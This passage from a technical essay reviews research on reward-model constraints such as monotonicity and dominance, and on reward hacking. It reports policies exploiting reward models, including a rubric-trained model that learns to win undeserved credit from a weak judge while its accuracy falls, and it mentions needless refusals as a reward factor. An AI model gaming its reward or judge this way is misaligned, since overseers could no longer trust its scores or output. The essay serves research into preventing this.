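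The best-of-$n$ curves are the paper's best evidence about reward hacking. With Gemma 2 2B, the responses chosen by the ordinary reward model had the highest proxy scores and the lowest gold scores, while those chosen by BNRM had the highest gold scores. One would expect this if BNRM were harder to exploit. However, the proxies and the gold model were all trained on Unified-Feedback, so the curves cannot reveal biases found throughout that data.

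The paper also trained two 8-billion-parameter policies against a BNRM reward, using the reinforcement learning algorithm PPO, and tested them on eight benchmarks. The printed averages for the policies before training are 62.8 and 55.7, but the eight scores in each column actually average 67.5 and 62.1. The correction removes much of the improvement:

| Policy | Before training | After training | Printed gain | Corrected gain |
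|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 67.5 | 75.0 | 12.2 | 7.5 |
| OpenRLHF-Llama3-8B-SFT | 62.1 | 62.3 | 6.6 | 0.2 |

Nearly all of the 7.5 points come from TriviaQA, a quiz test on which accuracy rose from 32.6% to 72.0%, and RACE, a reading test on which it rose from 66.5% to 83.3%. The policy is unlikely to have learned that many facts from a preference score, so the TriviaQA result probably reflects a change in how it formats answers. For the second policy, four of the five rival methods had a higher average than BNRM, and accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, fell by 12 points.

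GPT-4.1 and two human experts also compared the first policy's answers with those of the model before PPO on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests. GPT-4.1 preferred the trained policy in 50% of cases and the original model in 22%. The experts judged 50 pairs and preferred the trained policy in 51% of cases on average and the original in 31%. These judges had no part in training, so their preferences are better evidence than a gold model's scores. The results show that the training helped, but they don't show that the constraint did, because the comparison didn't include a policy trained on an ordinary reward.

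None of this tests whether the reward falls as harm rises. BNRM's factors are unlabeled during training, and GPT-5 interpreted some of them afterwards. It linked one to unsafe compliance. Another was active on needless refusals, such as declining to explain how to blow up a balloon, and also on explicit harmful instructions. Because no weight can be negative, the reward never falls when either factor rises and the others stay fixed. If GPT-5's interpretations are right, the model is monotone in the wrong direction for those factors.

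### Training on one attribute at a time

Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, come closer to testing dominance. Their method, Crome, adds comparisons to the training data instead of constraining the network:

1. For each question, a language model lists the attributes that should affect the quality of an answer, such as accuracy.
2. It rewrites an existing answer to be better or worse on one of them, changing as little else as possible.
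3. The developers also attach pairs of answers to an unrelated question and label each pair a tie, since neither answer is relevant.
4. They keep the new pairs that an ordinary reward model gets wrong or is unsure about.

If the scores of two tied answers differ by $\Delta$, the pair adds $-\tfrac12[\log\sigma(\Delta) + \log\sigma(-\Delta)]$ to the loss, a term that is lowest at $\Delta = 0$. Tied pairs therefore train the model not to score answers differently for length or style alone, and developers do not have to list those differences in advance.

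The next table gives results for reward models built on Gemma 2 9B. RRM is an earlier method that adds answers from other questions but does not vary attributes. The last three rows use a version of each model that takes both responses as input together and predicts which is better. This version does not guarantee transitivity.

| Test | Ordinary | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, one score per response | 79.1% | 83.5% | 85.5% |
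| RewardBench, responses read together | 81.2% | 82.5% | 87.8% |
| reWordBench (altered RewardBench pairs) | 60.0% | 64.7% | 73.1% |
| Pairs where the better answer is at least 100 tokens shorter | 63.5% | 67.7% | 83.2% |

reWordBench alters the text of the comparisons in 23 ways that should not change which response is better, such as paraphrasing or adding quotation marks. Crome beat RRM on 21 of them. But two of the alterations account for nearly half of its average lead, and when the alteration was to append code, Crome did 31 points worse than RRM. Training on attributes evidently makes a model more robust to many changes it has not seen, but not to all of them.

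Srivastava and colleagues also tested what caused the gains. With the attribute pairs alone, Crome's RewardBench accuracy was about 3.5 points above RRM's, and adding the tied pairs raised the lead to 5.4 points. Crome kept its advantage when RRM received as much extra data, so the quantity of data does not explain the result. Accuracy dropped when the rewritten answers varied superficial attributes such as emoji and length instead, so it seems to matter that the pairs concern attributes people care about. Crome was also more accurate than the language models that wrote its training pairs, so it did more than copy their judgements.

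The effect on policies was smaller. Srivastava and colleagues trained policies with DPO on preferences from each reward model and evaluated them on AlpacaEval 2.0, where an AI judge compares answers with those of a reference model. Adjusted for length, the win rate was 59.9% for the Crome policy, 56.2% for the RRM policy and 52.4% for the ordinary one. Without the adjustment, the rates were 78.5%, 79.6% and 77.7%. The Crome policy's answers were only 4% shorter than the ordinary policy's, although the Crome reward model had been about 20 points more accurate than the ordinary one on pairs where the better answer was shorter.

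In best-of-$n$ tests, GPT-4 compared the responses chosen by Crome with those chosen by the ordinary reward model:

| Responses to choose from | Crome wins | Ordinary wins | Ties | Crome's share of decided cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 28.1% | 13.9% | 58.1% | 67% |
| 8 | 34.3% | 17.2% | 48.4% | 67% |
| 16 | 39.9% | 20.5% | 39.5% | 66% |
| 32 | 44.8% | 21.9% | 33.3% | 67% |

Crome wins nearly the same share of decided cases regardless of the number of responses. Its overall lead grows with more responses because ties become rarer. If Crome's main advantage were resistance to hacking, we would expect its share of decided cases to rise as more responses increased the pressure. The stable share suggests instead that Crome is more accurate at every level of pressure tested.

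On WildGuardTest, a set of safety prompts, using Crome to choose among 32 responses reduced the success rate of harmful requests by two to three percentage points compared with the other reward models. The refusal rate on harmless prompts stayed about the same, so the improvement did not come from refusing prompts indiscriminately.

### Learning attributes without constraining the score

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, studied reward hacking on prompts unlike those used to train the reward model. They trained one network to output both an ordinary score, learned from comparisons, and ratings for attributes such as helpfulness, coherence and verbosity, learned from rated answers. The comparisons came from the Skywork80K dataset, and the policy's prompts came from Unified-Feedback.

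With a 2-billion-parameter reward model, some methods passed one test of reward hacking but failed another. With GRM, which trains a reward model to keep its ability to generate text, gold scores rose under PPO but fell under best-of-$n$. The reverse happened with ODIN, which learns separate rewards for quality and length. The joint model's gold score rose in both tests.

With a 7-billion-parameter reward model, the ordinary method showed no clear hacking on unfamiliar prompts either. The joint model still reached higher gold scores, but there was little hacking to prevent. In a separate experiment on familiar prompts, the ordinary model's gold score rose slowly under PPO and then declined while its proxy score kept rising, the usual sign of overoptimisation. The joint model's gold score rose throughout. Unfamiliar prompts are therefore not always the harder test, although the two experiments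 used different training data.

The results provide little evidence that dominance helps as a constraint. An average of the attribute ratings always satisfies dominance over those ratings, while the joint model's ordinary score is not guaranteed to. Yet that score alone performed about as well in policy training as a combination of the score and the ratings. Learning to rate attributes probably improved the features that both outputs share, and a rule for combining the ratings seems to have added little.

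Weak attribute ratings can also hurt performance. When Zhang and colleagues trained the two parts as separate models and averaged their outputs, the result did worse under best-of-$n$ than the ordinary score alone.

They also prove a theorem about the relationship between the two outputs. Under certain assumptions, including that responses with higher comparison scores tend to have higher attribute ratings, the average rating $r_m$ and the ordinary score $r_s$ satisfy

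$$r_m \ge c\,r_s - \varepsilon$$

for constants $c$ and $\varepsilon$. This guarantees a minimum average rating for a high-scoring response but does not put two responses in the right order. With $c = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 2$, scores of 5 and 4 guarantee average ratings of at least 3 and 2. The actual ratings could be 3 and 4.5, in which case the response with the lower score has the better ratings.

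### Switching monotonicity on and off

The cleanest test of monotonicity comes from outside language models. *Monotone Optimisation with Learned Projections* (Rashwan, Briggs et al., 2026) studies an optimiser that searches for the best solution within limits, such as a cap on resources. The optimiser has access to those limits only through a learned model, so it can exploit the model's errors much as a policy exploits a reward model's. The experimenters then score its solutions using the true limits.

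The experiments compared networks with and without monotonicity, and with and without homogeneity, which here means that doubling the inputs doubles the output. The functions being learned have both properties. Averaged over all the problems, adding monotonicity raised the result from 82.1% to 87.8% of what the optimiser achieved with the true limits when the network was homogeneous, and from 80.7% to 84.4% when it was not.

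These averages hide a large effect of the amount of training data. The paired differences that Rashwan and colleagues report for four families of problems imply the following average gains from monotonicity, in percentage points:

| | 512 training samples | 8,192 training samples |
|---|---|---|
| Homogeneous network | +10 | +2 |
| Network without homogeneity | +10 | −2 |

A monotonicity constraint is most useful when data are scarce, so it may help a reward model in regions that its comparisons barely cover. With plenty of data, a network can learn the pattern without the constraint, and imposing it may make that pattern harder to fit.

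Noise in the training data can also change the result. In one family of problems, Rashwan and colleagues trained networks on 512 samples whose outputs had been multiplied by random factors. At the highest noise level, the monotone network without homogeneity reached 36.7%, while the network with neither property reached 53.5%. With homogeneity, monotonicity helped slightly (56.3% against 54.6% without it). A true constraint can therefore make a learned function worse if other parts of the function can fit the noise, which matters for reward models because preference data are noisy.

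Even the unconstrained networks almost never violated monotonicity on inputs like those in training. Rashwan and colleagues argue that the guarantee is still valuable because the optimiser evaluates inputs outside that range. If so, testing a trained reward model on familiar responses will not show whether it needs the constraint. The researchers also found that error on held-out data was almost unrelated to the quality of the optimiser's solutions. Similarly, a reward model's ranking accuracy can fail to predict how good the resulting policy is.

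Violations were far more common in a simulation in *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility* (Tan, 2026). The networks predicted a bad outcome from a history of exposure to risk, where more exposure at any time always raises the true risk. Unconstrained networks broke monotonicity in 38–40% of test pairs, some of which were found by deliberately searching for violations. Penalizing violations reduced this only to 34–36%. Networks with monotonicity built in had no violations in 128,724 pairs.

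The two studies' results may differ because Rashwan and colleagues' networks learned mostly from exact values, while Tan's learned only from whether the bad outcome occurred, which depends partly on chance. A reward model also learns from choices that depend partly on chance, so Tan's violation rates are probably the better guide to what to expect.

Building in monotonicity barely changed accuracy in Tan's simulation, as measured by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen bad case gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen good one. Across five kinds of data, the difference in AUC between the constrained network and the better of two unconstrained sequence networks ranged from −0.0004 to +0.0023. The unconstrained networks' many violations of monotonicity therefore did little harm to accuracy on familiar data. More exposure was always worse in the simulation, so the comparison cannot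 show how much accuracy the constraint would lose where that is false.

On shifted data, the constrained network still had no violations, but its accuracy could fall. A simpler monotone model, which used a few fixed summaries of the history, was more robust to the shift. Tan also tested monotone tree ensembles, which give the same score to every input within a region. On inputs more extreme than any in training, their scores stopped changing, while a strictly increasing network continued to rank them. If a monotone reward model's score stopped changing beyond the worst harm in its training data, a policy that had reached that level could do more harm without losing any reward.

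## When does a constraint make a reward model worse?

In Tan's simulation, more exposure always raised the risk, so monotonicity was true by design. Developers can't be sure that it holds for what people value. If the constraint is false, the reward model is misspecified, and more data cannot correct the error.

### A false rule about length

Suppose the answers to a question come in five lengths, and the middle one is best. A developer who thinks longer answers are more thorough requires that the score never fall as length increases:

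| | Shortest | Short | Medium | Long | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Best non-decreasing fit | 1 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| A strictly increasing score | 1 | 2.24 | 2.25 | 2.26 | 2.27 |

The second row is the non-decreasing score with the smallest squared error. The values 4, 2 and 0 decrease, so the fit has to replace them with a common value. Their average is 2, which is below the 3 that comes before them, so the 3 joins the group as well. All four lengths, including the best and the worst, then get the same score, their average of 2.25.

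Error from noisy ratings shrinks as data accumulate. If people's ratings scatter around the true values with a standard deviation of 2, averaging $n$ ratings per length gives a mean squared error of $4/n$, which is 4 for one rating and 0.04 for 100. A non-decreasing score has an error of at least 1.75, however many ratings the developer collects. The constraint might still help on balance with one rating per length, by smoothing out noise, but with 100 it does far more harm than good. Monotonicity similarly helped Rashwan and colleagues' networks most when data were scarce.

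A policy that starts out using all five lengths equally often has an average true value of 2. Training it hard on the second row raises this slightly, to 2.25, because the fit gives the shortest answers low scores. Dominance requires a strictly increasing score, as in the third row, which fits the ratings almost exactly as well as the second. When the policy is trained on the third row, its average true value depends on $\tau$, the strength of the KL penalty. It is 2.15 with $\tau = 1$, 2.11 with $\tau = 0.1$ and 0.92 with $\tau = 0.01$. With $\tau = 0.001$ it is practically zero, because score gaps of only 0.01 are enough to make the policy nearly always give the longest answer, which is the worst one.

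### Good up to a point, or only in some places

The hump in this example is realistic. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) trained families of models to write at different lengths and measured their accuracy. In many settings, accuracy rose with length, peaked, and then levelled off or fell. With a small DeepSeek model, this happened on all four mathematics benchmarks. Each point on these curves is a separately trained model, so length was not the only thing that varied. Even so, a rule that longer reasoning never scores lower would probably be wrong.

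The opposite rule, that length must not affect the reward, can also be false. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) tries to remove the influence of length from reward models, but acknowledges that people often prefer more detailed answers and sometimes explicitly ask for them.

For some attributes, the direction of the preference changes with the context. *PrefPalette* (2025) found that wordiness had a correlation of 0.12 with preference on a Reddit forum for questions to historians, and −0.06 on one for sharing animated images. Both correlations are weak, but if shorter really is better on the second forum, a model that is not allowed to lower the score for length can at best ignore length there.

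People also differ in how much weight they give a feature. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), length carried the most weight in people's ratings of AI responses, although the survey of their priorities had never mentioned it. Participants who more often asked for shorter answers in their other conversations gave length less weight. This is evidence against using one weight for everybody, but it does not refute monotonicity, because a smaller weight need not be negative.

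### When the policy can inflate the measurement

A constraint that holds for an attribute may not hold for the way the attribute is measured. For example, more complete medical advice may always be better, other things equal, but the reward depends on a judge's verdict that the advice is complete, and the policy can learn to write incomplete advice that the judge rates as complete.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often this happens. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on rubrics for medical and science questions, with either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B) awarding the points. The reward was a weighted sum, so it always rose when the judge credited another desirable item. Every 25 training steps, they looked at the items that the policy had newly won credit for and asked three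 frontier models whether it deserved the credit. The table gives the share, by weight, that all three rejected:

| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of training with the weak judge, the policy was mostly learning to win undeserved credit. The three frontier models can also be wrong, but a separate medical benchmark supports this finding. With the weak judge, the policy's score on that benchmark peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while with the strong judge it was still improving when training ended.

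The judge made three kinds of mistakes about equally often: it accepted part of a multi-part requirement, inferred a claim the answer never made, or matched only the general topic. *MetaRubric* (2026) found an extreme version in which judges gave credit for items the answer omitted entirely. As training went on, reward rose while stronger judges found that the answers satisfied less of the rubric.

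A monotone reward never falls when a verdict improves, so it cannot penalize a set of verdicts for being suspiciously perfect.

### What the reward leaves out

A better judge cannot make up for an attribute missing from the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers from the medical policy trained with the strong judge to those from the untrained model. Frontier models that used the rubric preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts, but without the rubric, the same class of judges preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, completeness had risen by 1.07, while factual correctness had fallen by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

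About 90% of the rubrics' weight was on items that reward an answer for containing something, and only 8.6% was on items that check whether claims are true or that forbid something. It is easy to list the facts an answer should include but much harder to list every way it could mislead or ramble. After training, the policy met 42.5% of the items that reward content, up from 27.6%, but slightly fewer of the items that check truth or forbid something. These are correlations from one training run per setting, so they do not prove that the imbalance caused the decline.

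Optimization can also degrade an attribute that is on the list. *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* (2026) sorted rubric items by the aspect of quality they measure. As the total reward rose, the policy got worse on aspects that few items covered.

### A theorem about missing attributes

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, asked when omitting attributes from a proxy must lead to a bad outcome. In their model, a robot changes the world on a person's behalf. The state of the world is a list of $L$ attributes, $s = (s_1, \dots, s_L)$, and the person's utility $U(s)$ strictly increases in each one. Resources are limited, so only states with $C(s) \le 0$ are possible, where $C$ also strictly increases in each attribute. The robot maximises a proxy that depends on fewer than $L$ of the attributes and strictly increases in each of those.

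If the robot settles on a final state, every unmentioned attribute ends at its lowest possible level. Otherwise the robot could lower one of them a little, use the freed resources to raise a mentioned attribute, and increase the proxy. That alone need not be a disaster, since the lowest level may be tolerable. The main theorem says when the loss has no limit. Optimising any such proxy pushes utility below any level one cares to name, provided that:

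- the robot optimises all the way, driving the proxy to its highest attainable value;
- an unmentioned attribute can fall far enough;
- for every utility level $u$, the possible states worth at least $u$ form a bounded region.

The last condition is also necessary for a guarantee of this kind. Loosely, it means that going far enough in any direction becomes impossible or terrible. Suppose a mentioned attribute $x$ and an unmentioned one $y$ both start at 0, with $x + y \le 0$ as the limit on resources. If $U = x + y$, the robot can raise $x$ to 5 by lowering $y$ to −5, and utility stays at 0. The condition fails because the robot can keep trading $y$ for $x$ forever without losing utility. If $U = -e^{-x} - e^{-y}$, so that each attribute matters more as it becomes scarce, the same trade lowers utility from −2 to about −148, and trading ten units lowers it to about −22,000.

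Moderate optimisation can still help. In one of the paper's examples, a recommendation system has four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community wellbeing. Utility is their sum, and their squares may add up to at most 100. The proxy covers only the first two. If these start at 1 and the omitted two at 7 (my own illustrative numbers), utility starts at 16. Shifting resources evenly from the omitted pair to the covered pair raises utility to 20, when all four attributes equal 5, and then lowers it to 14.1, when the omitted two reach zero.

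For reward models, the important feature of the theorem is that the proxy already satisfies monotonicity and dominance over every attribute it includes, with the right direction for each, so imposing those axioms more strictly would change nothing.

### How strong is the theorem?

In the published NeurIPS reviews of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), one reviewer objected that the results depend heavily on the assumptions of strict increase and mostly restate simple intuitions. That is fair, though a simple intuition with exact conditions is easier to check against a real system. For example, a clearer written answer may also be shorter and more accurate, but the paper's model allows such all-round improvements only while there are resources to spare.

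Another reviewer criticised the proposed remedies. One is to have the robot leave unchanged any attributes that its proxy omits, but then a robot whose proxy omits the height of a tree would have to keep cutting the tree back as it grew. Another is to keep updating the proxy so that it covers the attributes that currently matter most. The designer would need the true utility function to know which those are, and could use that function as the reward instead.

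Later work finds that the damage depends on how the true goal and the proxy's error are distributed. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) models a proxy as the true goal plus an error. If the goal and the error are jointly normal and the goal varies more than the error, selecting for ever higher proxy values keeps raising the goal, even though the proxy and the goal become almost uncorrelated among the selected cases. If extreme errors are much more common than extreme values of the goal, selection mostly picks cases with large errors. In one such example, where large errors tend to accompany low values of the goal, the goal falls to its minimum.

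Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, reach a milder conclusion because they assume that training has partly instilled the true goal. Their agent divides limited effort among attributes, guided partly by the evaluation and partly by what the designer wants, and it never puts more than the ideal effort into unevaluated attributes. Suppose two attributes matter equally, quality is the square root of effort, and only one attribute is evaluated. If the evaluation and the true goal have equal influence, the agent splits its effort 80–20 instead of 50–50 and loses 5% of the possible value. If only the evaluation influences the agent, it loses 29%.

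They also argue that hacking grows without bound as agents gain tools, because evaluation covers an ever smaller share of what matters. Their model doesn't support that conclusion, because if evaluation covered nothing, the true goal alone would guide the agent, and it would divide its effort ideally.

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much information a designer would have to specify to make a reward safe for an extremely capable agent. The number of bits required grows as individual outcomes become harder to reach, because a designer who cannot predict which outcomes will be available must describe a great many. The basic theorem assumes that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of another, but axioms are useful exactly when it does. An extension lets the agent generalise perfectly within groups of similar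 outcomes, but the designer must still specify many bits if any given group is hard to reach.

Marklund and colleagues also prove that even a proxy with very little information can improve on the starting point if something like a KL penalty restrains the optimisation enough. The length example behaved this way, with a small gain at $\tau = 0.1$ and a collapse at $\tau = 0.001$.

### A penalty that lowered measured harm

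A constraint can also appear to work because of how its designers measure success. The clearest example comes from concept-based image classifiers, which first predict features a person can understand, such as the colour of a bird's wing, and then use them to name the species. When a user corrects a wrong feature, the answer sometimes gets worse, although the user would expect it to improve.

*Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a monotonic penalty, which raises the training loss whenever correcting one more feature increases the model's error. The paper defines the harm of a set of corrections as the average loss after them minus the average loss before. The penalty greatly reduced this harm and left accuracy almost unchanged.

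In *When Lower Harm Misleads* (November 2026), Lai, Yue and colleagues repeated the experiment and looked at the two losses separately. They used photographs of 200 bird species and 80 sets of 50 features. For each set, they trained otherwise identical models with and without the penalty, then corrected the features in 512 random orders and recorded the largest harm along the way.

The penalty lowered that harm in all 80 sets. It also raised the loss in all 80, both before and after correction. On average, the change in measured harm was

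$$\underbrace{0.0069}_{\text{rise in loss after correction}} - \underbrace{0.0111}_{\text{rise in loss before correction}} = -0.0042$$

Corrections looked less harmful mainly because the uncorrected predictions had become worse. They worsened only slightly, since a 0.011 rise in this loss means the typical probability given to the right species fell by about 1%. But judging by the harm figures alone, they would seem to have improved. Adjusting the models' overall confidence roughly halved the gap in loss but did not remove it from any of the 80 sets.

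In another experiment, Lai and colleagues gave both models the same uncorrected predictions, so that the penalty could affect only how the model responded to a correction. The penalised model kept 8.5% of the harm from first corrections and 9.3% of the benefit, so it had mostly learned to respond less. In the fully trained models, scaling down the ordinary model's response to corrections, typically to 13% of its size, could reduce harm as much as the penalty did, with a lower loss.

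The reason they suggest is that the penalty applies to each image on which a correction raises the loss, but a true fact can make the right answer seem less likely in a single case. For example, learning that a bird is white makes "crow" a less likely answer, even if the bird is a white crow. After training, 83% of the remaining penalty came from steps that lowered the average loss. The rule that a correction never hurts may hold on average but not for every image, and the penalty enforced it on each image.

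The same paper tests a different method, which trains for the worst case, on breast ultrasound scans. There too, harm fell in all 21 comparisons and the benefit of corrections fell by more.

None of these systems is a reward model, so the figures do not carry over, but the same measurement problem arises for reward models. A reward model can have fewer monotonicity violations because its scores respond less to harm, and a constant score has none. Anyone who reports fewer violations should also report whether the scores still separate good responses from bad ones.

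### Can a coherent score be a bad one?

A good reward with its sign reversed is as coherent as the original. It still ranks every pair, contains no cycles and satisfies independence over lotteries, because reversing every preference preserves each of these properties. Andrews's penalties therefore assign the same score to both. Dominance can distinguish them, but the proxies in the theorem above satisfy dominance over the attributes they include and still lead to disastrous outcomes. Coherence may even make matters worse, because a policy can pursue a consistent bad goal more effectively than an inconsistent one.

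Defenders of axioms can accept all this, because an axiom is supposed to narrow the range of possible errors, and the values must come from the data. For example, the four responses A to D in the first section can be ranked in 24 ways. Dominance leaves four of these rankings, with A above B above D and C in any position, so the data are needed only to place C.

That defence holds only if the axiom is true. Strict monotonicity in length rules out all but one of the 120 possible rankings of the five lengths, and the remaining ranking is wrong. An axiom that rules out more rankings saves more data, but a developer should also want more evidence for it before imposing it.

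### Safeguards

One safeguard is to impose a constraint only where it is believable. In the length example, the developer could require the score to rise up to the medium length and fall after it, which fits the true values exactly. Misplacing the peak does limited damage. If the developer places it at "long", the best fit is 1, 3, 3, 3, 0, with a mean squared error of 0.4 instead of 1.75.

The nearest test of this idea is in robotics. *Learning Contextually-Adaptive Rewards via Calibrated Features* (2025) presents a method for learning how the importance of a feature, such as a robot's distance from a stove, depends on context, such as whether the stove is on. Seven of its 12 participants described the same general preference about the stove, and five had individual variations. One user wanted the robot to avoid the space directly above the stove even when the stove was off. Such conditions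 may therefore have to come from users. Nobody appears to have tested a conditional monotonicity constraint in a reward model for language.

A soft penalty lets strong evidence override the rule. Suppose the developer adds half the square of every drop in reward between neighbouring lengths to the squared error. The best fit becomes 1, 3, 3.33, 2, 0.67, which is distorted but still ranks all five lengths correctly. If the developer sums the error over all ratings and keeps the penalty's weight fixed, more data will gradually remove the distortion, whereas under a hard constraint it never will. The drawback is that even when the rule is true, a soft penalty doesn't guarantee that the model will follow it.

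Lai and colleagues tried several weights for the monotonic penalty on the bird classifiers. Weights of 10 and above raised the loss after partial correction. Weights of 1 and 3 did not, but they achieved only 10% and 28% of the reduction in harm seen at the original weight of 100.

Other safeguards address inflated measurements. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) scores all of a prompt's answers on a random part of the rubric, redrawn at each training step, so that the policy cannot tailor its answers to a fixed list. This may make individual items harder to exploit, but it cannot account for an attribute missing from the full rubric. A stronger judge helps somewhat with both problems. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, it reduced the decline in overall quality from 2.26 points to 0.95 in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science.

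The most direct safeguard is to test an axiom on human judgements before imposing it. A developer would write pairs of responses that differ in one attribute, covering many kinds of request and the attribute's whole range, and ask people which they prefer. The developer could also train the model with and without the constraint and compare the two on held-out judgements. If the constraint is true, the constrained model should do nearly as well as the unconstrained one. In the length example, it would do visibly worse.

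No published study appears to have tested a constraint on a reward model against people's choices. Rosset and colleagues came closest, but they tested constructed training pairs rather than a constraint, and their 70% threshold is much too lenient for a rule with no exceptions. Rare exceptions are also easy to miss. If an axiom fails for 2% of the kinds of request, a sample of 100 kinds has a 13% chance of containing no exception.

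The choice of judgements used to test a constraint also matters. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) compared preferences between answers to clinical cases with separate ratings of those answers. In both short and long cases, the more preferred answers tended to do worse on safety-critical criteria. They were also longer. A test based on such preferences could reject the rule that harm lowers the score and accept the rule that length raises it. To test an axiom about harm, developers would do better to ask people who can recognise the harm, and to ask them about it directly.
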